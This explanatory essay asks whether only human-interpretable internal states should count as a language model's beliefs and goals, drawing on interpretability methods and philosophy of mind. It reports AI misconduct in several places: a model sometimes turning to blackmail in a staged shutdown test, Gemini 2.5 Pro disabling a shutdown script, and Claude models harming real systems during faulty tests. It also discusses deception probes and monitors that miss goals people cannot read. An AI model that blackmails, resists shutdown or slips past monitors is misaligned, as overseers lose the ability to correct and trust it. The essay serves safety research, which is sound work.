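# Safety costs of counting only human-interpretable representations as a model's beliefs and goals

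## What it means to define a model's thinking by what people can read

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained model is doing. Much of it examines the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. Researchers usually credit a model with a belief or a goal once they have found an internal pattern and can say in words what it means. This is a sensible working habit, but if it were treated as a definition, a model would have no beliefs or goals except the ones people can read.

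Safety work depends on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. To find out whether a model is deceiving its developers, for example, researchers have to learn what it takes to be true and what outcome it is pursuing. Their rule for what counts as a belief therefore also determines what they look for.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers at each token's position. It processes the text in successive stages called layers, which all read from this list and write back to it. The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the list at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, a single fixed multiplication turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses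 those scores to produce the next token. An *activation* is the list at one layer and one position.

Some patterns in those numbers stand for things. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. The researchers had Claude complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Neither the sentence nor the answer contained the word "spider", but the researchers found a pattern for it partway through the layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A *representation* is an internal pattern that tracks something across contexts and that the model uses in later computation. Most patterns one could pick out of an activation meet neither condition.

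A *feature* is a candidate unit of representation. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of possible activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is how strongly that feature is present. A model can hold more features than an activation has numbers by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Features are only "candidate" units because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports, nobody yet has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

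One common tool for finding representations is a *probe*, a small classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect activations from transcripts they have labelled honest or deceptive and train the classifier to distinguish them. The probe can only detect what somebody thought to label, and the labels may be unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that labelling a transcript as strategic deception already requires a claim about what the model believed and wanted.

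A *sparse autoencoder* is a two-layer network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Training rewards it for rebuilding accurately while using few entries. Each entry corresponds to one direction, so the result is a large dictionary of candidate features. In the best-known case, from 2024, a list of somewhat over 10,000 numbers became a list of 34 million, of which around 100 were nonzero at a time. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate an entry and writes a *gloss*, a short description in ordinary language of what the entry stands for. Some entries never get a convincing gloss, and the rebuilt activation always misses part of the original.

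A *monitor* is any system that watches a model's text, actions or activations and flags possible danger. Examples include a probe and a second model that reads the first model's written reasoning.

### Why an active concept is not yet a goal

Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are stances toward something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. If Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and someone else fears or doubts it, they have different attitudes toward the same proposition.

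After finding which concepts are active in a model, we still need to work out what proposition they form and what attitude the model takes towards it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if a better tool showed that the proposition was that humans get killed, the model might be aiming at that outcome, expecting it, trying to prevent it, or summarising the plot of a film. The same two concepts would be active in each case, but a safety team would react very differently to each.

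In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout of its activations as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it read the shutdown notice. The model never resorted to blackmail in the unmodified test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The word "blackmail" in a readout is consistent with both a model that will threaten someone and one that has recognized the scenario as a test.

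Whether language models have beliefs in the full human sense is a separate dispute. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted, and it uses the word without assuming that models have minds or are conscious. This limited sense is enough for safety purposes. A belief is then whatever the model uses as its picture of how things are, and a goal is whatever its actions aim at.

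### The legibility definition

Under the *legibility definition*, an internal state of a model counts as a belief or a goal only if people can interpret it. Legibility is necessary but not sufficient. Models track the number of characters in a line of text, for example, and a perfectly readable counter like this need not be a belief or a goal in any interesting sense. People can interpret a state if they can describe it adequately with the concepts and tools they have now. A description is adequate if someone who knew nothing else about the state could use it to predict, on new inputs, when the state will be active and roughly what it will do.

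Hardly anyone says outright that a model's thinking includes only what people can read. The closest published claim is a definition that Elhage and colleagues considered but did not adopt, which counted only human-understandable concepts present in the input as features. They objected that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, might discover an important chemical structure that people do not at first understand, and it would be odd to say that the system had no feature for it. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, whether or not people understand it. They were writing about features, not beliefs, but the objection applies to beliefs with little change.

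The legibility definition is easy to confuse with a research method. Sharkey and colleagues describe "concept-based interpretability", in which researchers propose a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. They contrast it with "reverse engineering", in which researchers take the network apart first and describe the pieces later. Researchers can start from human concepts without thinking that a model contains nothing else, since those concepts may just be the easiest place to begin. But the method biases what they find. Searches that start from human labels will mostly turn up things that humans have labels for, so even many successes are poor evidence about the rest of the model.

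The other is a report that lists only what a tool found. The tool in the spider experiment, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the lens approximate and incomplete, in part because it only picks up concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic puts the readable part at less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Such a report defines the model's thinking by what people can read only if somebody assumes that whatever is missing from the list is also missing from the model, as when "we found no deceptive goal" in a lab notebook becomes "it has no deceptive goal" in a risk assessment.

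### What lies outside the readable part

Let M be the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and let H be the part of M that people can interpret. Then X = M \ H ("M minus H") is the part that people cannot interpret. This notation comes from *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which argues that X may contain distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists.

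An earlier paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), used the same letters a little differently. There, H was everything that humans know, so it overlapped with M without being part of it, and M minus H was knowledge that only the machine had. Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge in a chess program because they hoped to teach it to grandmasters. In their usage, something outside H can later become part of it.

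That matters because a distinction can be in X for three quite different reasons:

- **Unexamined.** Nobody has looked. Given how many features a large model has, a great deal of X may be of this kind, and some of it may turn out to be dull.
- **Unglossed.** People have found the representation and tried to describe it, and no adequate gloss has turned up so far.
- **Untranslatable.** No human concept, whether people have it already or could learn it, would give an adequate gloss.

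A representation does not belong in X just because it is strange. Pierucci and colleagues invent a representation called "Echoid", which raises the chance that words far apart in a text share some feature of spelling. Although it is hard to see what use a model would have for Echoid, this description of it is complete, so it belongs in H once somebody has found it.

The same paper gives a better hypothetical test case, in which a single feature is active on five unlike inputs: a deceptive promise in a conversation, a musical cadence that seems about to resolve but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which what the viewer noticed first turns out to be background. When training ends, the feature is in M but nobody knows it exists, so it is unexamined.

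Now suppose a team trains a sparse autoencoder on the model and finds the feature among millions of others. The team can measure it, and amplifying it has repeatable effects on what the model writes. An automatic labeller produces the gloss "surprise", which seems to fit all five inputs. But the gloss fails, because the feature doesn't activate on a sudden car crash in a story or on most other surprises. This leaves the feature without a gloss, so it is still in X even though the team knows a good deal about it.

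Later someone notices that in the five original cases something arrives late and changes what the earlier parts were doing, whereas a crash only adds an event. If that description is right, the feature should also respond to sentences like "The old man the boats", where the reader has to go back and reread "man" as a verb. It does, and it also responds to other cases that the new description predicts, so the feature has moved into H.

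If every attempt to describe the feature had failed for years, people might have begun to suspect that it was untranslatable. Failed attempts couldn't establish that, because an untranslatable feature is one that no concept people could ever learn would capture. A description that seems right can also turn out to be inexact. Chalmers notes that the 2024 dictionary's well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature can also activate for other bridges, so the obvious description was at best a rough one.

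Under the legibility definition, the imagined model's feature became eligible to be part of a belief when someone had a new idea about grammar, even though nothing inside the model had changed. A defender could avoid this by reading "can interpret" as "could ever interpret", which would exclude only untranslatable states. But nobody could then apply the rule, because ruling out a state would require showing that no learnable concept fits it.

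### Three ways to count

There are two main alternatives to counting only what people can interpret. One is to count everything the model uses, which means all of M, interpretable or not. This stays closest to how the model works, but it is broad. M includes even the line-length counter, so we would need a further criterion to distinguish beliefs, goals and bookkeeping.

The other alternative is to count by causal role, so that a state is a belief or a goal because of what causes it and what it causes. In a typical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing that an action would lead to some outcome, together with wanting that outcome, tends to cause an intention to act. A closely related view, *interpretationism*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Smith and colleagues adopt a pragmatic version of this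 view, on which an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but is not necessary.

These views can disagree about which features count as a model's goals. Suppose a feature reliably leads a coding model to hide its mistakes, but no one has interpreted it. People who count only what they can interpret have to leave it out. People who count whatever the model uses will include it, and people who count by causal role will include it if it works like a goal, for instance by drawing on the model's beliefs to choose different means in different situations.

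A chess program might often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another. Smith and colleagues point out that each of these moves might come separately from the program's search through possible moves, with no "discovered attack" feature anywhere inside. An opponent could still predict the program's play by assuming it likes the tactic. Counting by causal role allows for that liking, but someone looking for it in M, with or without glosses, will not find it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds attributions of belief useful for describing what models do, but leaves open whether a belief requires any particular kind of internal state.

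How much the choice of definition matters in practice depends largely on facts about trained models. If X were empty, or held nothing worse than Echoid, then counting what people can interpret would give nearly the same result as counting what the model uses, and the legibility definition would do little harm to safety work. The relevant questions are whether models use concepts that people lack, whether superposition keeps even ordinary concepts off a readable list, how much internal activity can be put into words at all, and whether a monitor built from readable concepts would miss anything dangerous. If people can reliably monitor a state that they cannot name, a safety team could stop requiring that someone explain the state before the team takes it seriously.

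## The case for counting only what people can interpret

Hardly anyone defends the legibility definition in print, so a defender has to build the case from arguments made for other purposes. The most ambitious comes from the philosophy of language. To credit a system with a belief, we have to replace the P in "S believes that P" with a sentence of our own. If no sentence of ours would ever do, it is hard to say what belief we are crediting the system with. Saying that it believes something no one could state sounds more like failing to attribute a belief than attributing one.

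### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, develops this thought into an argument against conceptual relativism. According to this doctrine, different people, cultures or periods organise their experience with different systems of concepts, so the beliefs of one may have no counterpart in another. Davidson first ties concepts to languages. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate one group's language into the other's. We can then ask whether the idea of a language we could not translate at all makes sense.

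A quick argument against the possibility of an untranslatable language is that any evidence that a creature's noises can't be translated is also evidence that they aren't speech. Davidson believes this but won't assume it, because that would only make translatability part of the definition of a language. The legibility definition has the same fault if its defenders simply assert it. Imagining a chain of languages, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too remote for us, doesn't establish that an untranslatable language is possible either. We would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian only because they told us so, and we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

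To believe in an untranslatable language, then, we need some way other than translation to recognise it as a language. Davidson finds two suggestions in the writers he criticises. One is that a language is whatever organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and someone told to organise the closet itself, and not the shoes and shirts, would not know where to start. Likewise, a language that organises the world has to pick out things in the world, and one that organises experience has to pick out episodes such as losing a button or hearing an oboe. We can recognise that a language is doing either only if it divides things up much as we do, which would make it very like ours.

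On the other suggestion, a language or theory is whatever fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so talk of fitting adds nothing to talk of truth. An alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. Here the argument relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a test for any theory of truth for a language L. For every sentence s of L, the theory must entail a statement of this form:

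s is true if and only if p

A theory of truth for German, written in English, has to entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" are an English translation of the German sentence. In a theory of truth for English, they would be the original sentence itself. Davidson takes this test to capture our best intuition about truth. Since the test uses translation, he concludes that we cannot make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable.

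This last step is the weakest. Tarski's test concerns what a theory written in English must entail. If we cannot write such a theory for some language, it does not obviously follow that the language contains no truths.

Davidson then turns to partial failure, where we can translate much of a language but not all of it. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, and they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) If the light is good and the view is clear, your companion is more likely to be using "yawl" for what you call a ketch than to have mistaken the boat. An interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, starting only from which sentences they hold true. The interpreter must therefore begin by assuming that they are right about most things, which Davidson calls charity. Even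 then, when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to say that the difference lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs. Davidson concludes that we could never have grounds for saying that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours.

The same choice comes up in interpretability. Imagine a feature that responds to most of what we call deception, also responds to tactful omissions, and does not respond to bluffing in poker. We could say that the model has its own concept, which overlaps with ours, or that it has our concept and holds odd opinions about tact and poker. On Davidson's view, nothing settles which description is right, and we lose little by choosing the second, which puts the model's peculiarity into our words as a short list of disagreements.

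Defenders of the legibility definition can argue that to show an internal state is a belief, researchers have to show that it varies with how things are, and they have to describe how things are in their own terms. Any evidence good enough to establish the belief would therefore already provide most of an interpretation that people can understand. A state for which no such evidence could exist might still affect the output, but that wouldn't be enough to make it a belief, since rounding errors affect the output too.

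However, Davidson's paper supports this defender less than it first seems to. Its argument against total failure of translation doesn't apply to a model that converses fluently in English. The worry about such a model is that some of its content can't be described by people, and Davidson allows for partial failures of this kind. He accepts that one language may have simple predicates that match none in another, and that we can make sense of the mismatch because the language around it can be translated. He also doesn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme. He argues that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, we cannot intelligibly say that they are the same either. The paper therefore gives no reason for confidence that a network thinks in human concepts.

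### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson while attacking the broader thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Nagel imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They cannot grasp many truths, including much of mathematics, but those truths still hold. Suppose one of these people wonders whether there are things that he and others like him can never understand, and a companion uses Davidson's argument to tell him that the question is meaningless. We can see that the companion is wrong, because we understand some of those things. Similarly, beings might exist whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed theirs, and such beings might grasp truths that we never could.

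Nagel's case is about truths, but it also applies to beliefs. Adults have beliefs about compound interest and the separation of powers, but people with a permanent mental age of nine would have to deny this if they applied the legibility definition to adults. Edward makes a related argument in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* A philosopher might identify some feature of mental life that the nine-year-olds cannot conceive of, although their own minds have it. By analogy, our minds may have features that we cannot conceive of, so we might not be able to read even a mind built just like ours.

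Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, complains that Nagel explains why it is natural to reject Davidson's conclusion but never answers Davidson's reason for it, the appeal to Tarski. Edward compares this to answering determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. The complaint is fair, but Nagel's reply still has some force. If an argument would lead the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion, something is probably wrong with it, even if we cannot yet identify the bad step.

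Nagel's example has two other limits. The nine-year-olds can translate most of what adults say, so the example shows only a partial failure of translation and leaves total failure as puzzling as Davidson made it. This matters little here, because partial failure is the case that bears on language models. More importantly, Nagel shows only that thoughts beyond our reach are possible, so we would have to study trained networks to find out whether any of them have such thoughts.

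Edward also offers a better example than Nagel's, one that counts more strongly against the legibility definition. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show the moves on the board, but the child cannot follow. Further tests suggest that the child will never follow any but the simplest cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as *king* and *move*. A truth can therefore be expressible in a person's language and still be beyond their understanding.

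Edward uses the example to defend Davidson, who can now grant that some truths will always be beyond us while maintaining that our language could express them. But this defence means that the legibility definition loses its strongest support. Suppose a correct account of a feature, written in English, ran to ten thousand pages, and nobody could hold enough of it in mind to predict what the feature would do next. The account would satisfy Davidson, but the feature would still fail the definition because the account would not be an adequate gloss.

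The legibility definition is also much stricter than the thesis Nagel attacked as too strict. That thesis was about what we could possibly conceive, including things we can't conceive yet. As Edward explains, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of it falling, but can learn to. The legibility definition counts only what people can interpret with the concepts and tools they have now.

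### Who does the interpreting?

Davidson's other contribution to the case is interpretationism, a view he shares credit for with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which having a belief is a matter of whether attributing it explains behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that an attribution explains behaviour well only if its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. They call these requirements accuracy, power and tractability. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use but has no power, because we can tell that the apple wants to fall only from its falling. "She wants coffee" has both power and tractability. We can use it to predict that she will stop wanting coffee after several cups and may want it again tomorrow, which nobody could work out in practice from the physics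 of her atoms.

Language models look more like the coffee drinker than the apple. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history may add that Lu reads French and holds office hours. It is far easier to explain this by saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor than by working from the training data and learned weights, though that is possible in principle. Attributing beliefs can remain useful even when the model makes things up. If it says, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If a model gave radically inconsistent answers about everything, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs.

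Lederman and Mahowald report that interpretationists do not let actual people decide which beliefs a system has. If they did, a system would have only the beliefs that people can find in it, which is close to the legibility definition. But people can be satisfied with bad explanations. An ancient animist might have been satisfied that an apple's desire explained its fall, and a person might talk for an hour with ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked from simple scripts, and come away convinced that it had beliefs. Both would be mistaken. People's judgment doesn't settle whether an explanation is good, so a good explanation may exist even if nobody has thought of it.

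Davidson came closest to requiring an actual interpreter in his later work. *Davidson's New Cogito*, an essay by Nagel that is more sympathetic than his book, presents Davidson as arguing that the content of our thoughts depends on our relations to things outside us, including other thinkers. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes a 1992 version in which Davidson says that unless a second creature responds to the first, there is no answer to whether the first is thinking about, say, a table or a sensation on its own skin. Byrne finds this extraordinary, since it apparently implies that if nobody ever overheard him say "chair", there would be no fact about what he used the word to refer to. Even if Davidson were right, the requirement would give little support to the legibility definition. It could be met by other creatures that respond to the same things, and a chatbot that talks with people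 all day arguably has many of those, whether or not anyone has looked at its activations.

Perhaps, then, the interpreter is an idealised person. Byrne gives this version its clearest statement, and calls it interpretivism:

x believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.

Interpretivists hold that it is true a priori that there cannot be a belief the Ideal Interpreter would miss. Byrne distinguishes two such interpreters. The Homely Interpreter, which he finds in Dennett, uses the methods we all use on each other, but never tires or makes mistakes, and can watch from every angle with hidden cameras. Davidson's Radical Interpreter works like a scientifically minded visitor to an utterly strange land and begins from data such as "this system produced 'es regnet' when it was raining".

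Byrne thinks both versions fail, because there are beliefs that either interpreter would miss. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest, deep in thought, and notice a rabbit in the grass. You don't react, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but an observer couldn't have known this from anything you did. An interpreter would have to know what you *would* have done if, say, you had met a rabbit hunter around the next bend, and people who interpret each other don't know much about what would have happened in situations that never arose. The developers of a language model are better placed, since they can restart it from the same point and add the hunter, but they can only test the situations they think of.

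In another of Byrne's examples, a believer with extraordinary powers of perception believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If a Homely Interpreter started to observe him, however subtly, he would notice and give up the belief, so no such interpreter could ever discover it. The same difficulty arises when people try to learn a model's beliefs about real use by testing it, if the model can tell a test from real use.

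Idealising the interpreter also raises the question of how human the interpreter has to remain. Byrne observes that if the Ideal Interpreter is an idealised *human being*, there could be no believers whose language humans could not interpret. He suggests that this may be a reason to reject Davidson's version outright. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues against any limit on what the interpreter knows. Its example is creatures as much like us as possible, except that they see ultraviolet as bees do. We would not want to deny that they have beliefs about ultraviolet colours just because our unaided eyes cannot detect those colours, so we would rely on optics to interpret them. But once the interpreter may use optics, the paper argues, there is no principled place to stop short of an interpreter who knows all the facts.

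The same paper considers whether the interpreter's *interests* should count. We call the stuff in the sea "water" and the stuff in a teacup "tea", even though seawater contains far more besides H₂O than tea does, so our naming depends on human concerns as well as chemistry. A lion has other concerns, and a correct interpretation of a lion would have to follow those rather than ours. On this account, the interpreter and the creature need to share only a sensitivity to truth. The legibility definition, by contrast, makes what the creature believes depend on the interpreter's present vocabulary. An interpreter who knew everything and adopted the subject's concerns could easily interpret features that an interpretability team cannot.

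Dennett's considered view doesn't require the interpreter to be a person. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he asks when a pattern in some data is really there. Suppose a grid of black and white dots forms a row of bars, with some dots flipped at random. One can transmit the picture dot by dot, or send "bars of this width" with a list of exceptions. If the second message is shorter, the picture contains a real pattern. Dennett adds that this holds "whether or not anyone can concoct" the shorter description. Creatures with other senses or interests might spot real patterns that we miss. Beliefs, for Dennett, are patterns of this kind in behaviour. Describing a person or a chess computer in terms of what it believes and wants lets us predict much of its behaviour with little effort, though with some errors. Anything that can exploit the pattern could serve as the interpreter.

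A defender of the legibility definition can still draw one argument from interpretationism. Tractability means that predictions are easy to derive, but how easy they are depends on who is deriving them. A person has no hope of predicting a model's next action from ten million feature values, though another network might do it easily. If an explanation has to be easy for *people*, then what counts as a belief depends partly on human limits.

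But this would be a limit on explanations of behaviour, whereas the legibility definition is about internal states. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism does not require a belief to have any particular internal correlate, such as a neuron. A model could have obvious desires even if nobody could interpret any of its activations. So Dennett and Davidson give the legibility definition much less support than their talk of interpreters suggests. The definition would follow only if actual people had to succeed in interpreting each belief, and neither philosopher requires that.

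### Practical reasons for the rule

The practical case for counting only interpretable representations is that claims about them are easier to test, and it does not depend on any theory of belief. If researchers interpret a feature as "doubt about whether the user is telling the truth", they can collect transcripts full of suspicion and check whether the feature activates. If it does not, they have evidence that their interpretation is wrong. The claim that a model has a goal nobody can describe is much harder to refute, and a field that accepts many such claims will have trouble correcting its mistakes.

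A second practical reason is that people see minds too readily, so it seems prudent to require a description in human terms before anyone claims that a network has a hidden purpose. However, this is a weak safeguard, because people can clearly describe minds that don't exist. An animist can say that "the apple wants to fall," and people who were taken in by ELIZA could no doubt have described its feelings at length. Both attributions fail because they predict badly. The requirement only rules out invented minds that are too mysterious to describe, which may be a minority.

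The best practical reason is that people can act on a finding they understand. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish its assigned tasks. The model's written reasoning suggested that it treated finishing the tasks as the more important instruction, although the behavior looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the tasks, and the model stopped resisting. They would not have known what to change if they had learned only that some unexplained feature was active during the resistance.

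Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this attitude as a general policy later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had concluded that progress toward reverse-engineering whole networks had been disappointing. It proposed to start from concrete problems in making advanced AI safe, to measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and to try the simplest method first, even when that is just reading the model's output or changing its prompt. The team kept research on model internals, but asked that it help with such problems.

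This is advice about how researchers should spend their time. It is easy to confuse with the legibility definition because both favour findings that someone can use, but it doesn't define belief or goal, or claim that whatever researchers cannot interpret plays no part in the model's thinking. If anything, it implies the opposite, since the team gave up on near-complete understanding because so much of the network was hard to explain. A pragmatist also has no reason to insist on a human-readable description, and would use a feature without one if it predicted sabotage better than any readable feature.

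The practical case as a whole likewise supports a rule about what to *assert*. Researchers would attribute a specific belief or goal to a model only after describing it in words and testing that description. They can do this and still list, in the same audit, unexplained features that affect the model's behaviour. The legibility definition would remove those features from the list of possible goals, and none of the practical reasons requires that.

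### If the assistant is a human-like character

The remaining argument for the definition is a claim about how chatbots are made. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah, starts from the fact that a language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it by and about people. Representing what a story character or forum poster believes and wants helps the model predict what they will say next, so it learns to simulate many characters. Later training, which turns the model into a product, selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, people who talk to a chatbot are talking to something like a character, whose psychology can largely be described in the terms we use for human characters.

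The model explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers train a chatbot to write insecure code without telling the user, it can become malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, say for a class on security. This difference is hard to explain if training only teaches a coding habit, but it makes sense if training shifts the network's estimate of what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's program is probably unpleasant in other ways, unlike someone who supplies them for a class. Marks, Lindsey and Olah therefore recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms, within limits.

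If this account covered everything, the legibility definition would look reasonable. All the beliefs and goals would belong to the Assistant, whose psychology the network assembled from human materials, and the rest of the network would be machinery for working out what the Assistant says next. Much of that machinery might be unreadable, but that wouldn't be a reason to attribute more beliefs and goals to it, just as we don't assume a novelist's brain contains extra characters because most of its activity is unreadable.

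Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona accounts for. They describe a rival view in which the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People often illustrate this view with a shoggoth, a formless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. There are positions in between, and further training could move a model from one towards another.

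Even if the persona account is complete, it gives less than the legibility definition requires. It implies that the model's goals can be described in human terms, but researchers may still not have found the internal states that fit the description. More importantly, a complete account would make the definition unnecessary. Someone who counts whatever the model uses to choose its ends, or whatever plays the causal role of a goal, would count only the Assistant's goals, because the network has no others. The definitions give different results only if the account is incomplete and something outside the persona is pursuing ends that people cannot yet describe. A safety team using the legibility definition would then wrongly conclude that the network has no such goals, in the case where it most needs to be right.

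## The case that model cognition extends beyond human concepts

The legibility definition does harm only if models use something that people can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call an internal pattern that represents such a distinction a *xeno-representation*, and the study of such patterns *xeno-interpretability*. Their claim is more specific than most talk of alien minds. A model could be far more capable than any person, want things that no person wants, or come up with scientific ideas that no research group would have reached, and we might still be able to describe its abilities, goals and ideas in ordinary language.

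Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of a xeno-representation, and they say their examples are hypothetical. They also discuss real incidents from 2026, including several in which Claude models took harmful actions against real computer systems during faulty security tests. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Pierucci and colleagues use this incident to show that a model's readable reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its actions, but they warn readers not to treat it as evidence of a xeno-representation.

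One of Pierucci and colleagues' thought experiments concerns the midpoint between two unrelated concepts. Affection, ambivalence and dislike all lie between love and hate, but nothing obvious lies between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents love and the theorem as lists of numbers, however, anyone can compute a midpoint by averaging the two lists. Pierucci and colleagues grant that the midpoint's existence means nothing by itself. It would be interesting if pushing the model's activations from one end towards the other changed its writing in a smooth and repeatable way that no existing concept captured.

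### Finding a representation before knowing what it means

The paper's most useful idea is to separate *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say how to locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity, and intervene on it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can also say, in human terms, what distinction it encodes. Researchers can identify something without being able to interpret it. Biologists, for example, can describe the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whale calls in detail, but they don't know what most of the calls are for.

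Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find it reliably across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results, while the structure itself stays the same.

The second test compares two interventions. Let V be the candidate's value and Y some outcome that researchers can measure. The candidate matters to the outcome if

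P(Y | do(V = v + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(V = v))

where "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves and don't wait for an input that happens to produce it. Almost any large change to an activation will disrupt a model somehow, so they also have to try random changes of the same size. And they have to confirm the effect on fresh data, because anyone who searches through enough features and outcomes will find a striking pair by luck. The outcome itself can be meaningless to us. It might be whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

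The first two tests are good practice for any claim about a model's internals, so only the third can distinguish a xeno-representation from an ordinary one, and it is the least reliable of the three. Suppose a tool fails to separate two familiar features and returns one direction that responds to both French cooking and tax deadlines. Researchers could find this direction repeatedly, and changing it would have real effects. An automatic labeller might call it "recipes" on one sample of text and "paperwork" on the next. The direction would then pass all three tests even though it only combines two familiar features. Pierucci and colleagues would treat a candidate as stronger if independent methods recovered the same structure. This helps, but methods that rely on the same assumption can make the same mistake.

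Even if a candidate passes for better reasons, we know only that no one has yet described it in human terms, since failed attempts don't prove that such a description is impossible. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a representation with a well-established causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

### The cardinality argument

The paper also argues formally that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. Let Z be the set of all states that a network could be in at some point in its computation. A property is any subset of Z, such as "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t", and the set of all properties is the power set P(Z). A description is a finite string of symbols in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. There are only countably many descriptions, because we could list every finite string, starting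 with the shortest. But if Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that P(Z) is uncountable, so some properties of the network's states have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct but shows very little about trained models. Any subset of states counts as a property here, including countless arbitrary ones that play no part in the network's computation. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that which properties a model uses is an empirical question. Their point can be taken further. A trained network is a finite file of numbers plus a program that runs it, so any distinction it uses has a finite description of roughly this form: load this file, run it to this layer, combine the activations according to this formula, and check whether the result exceeds this threshold. No actual network, then, uses the properties that, by Cantor's theorem, have no finite description.

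The assumption that Z is infinite is also false of real networks, because computers store numbers at limited precision. The paper concedes this too, and argues instead from the length of the descriptions required. A network with N possible states has 2^N possible properties. An activation of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^160,000 possible states, so specifying an arbitrary property of those states would typically take about 2^160,000 bits, more than any physical memory could hold. A direction is a list of 10,000 numbers, which fits in 20 kilobytes at the same precision.

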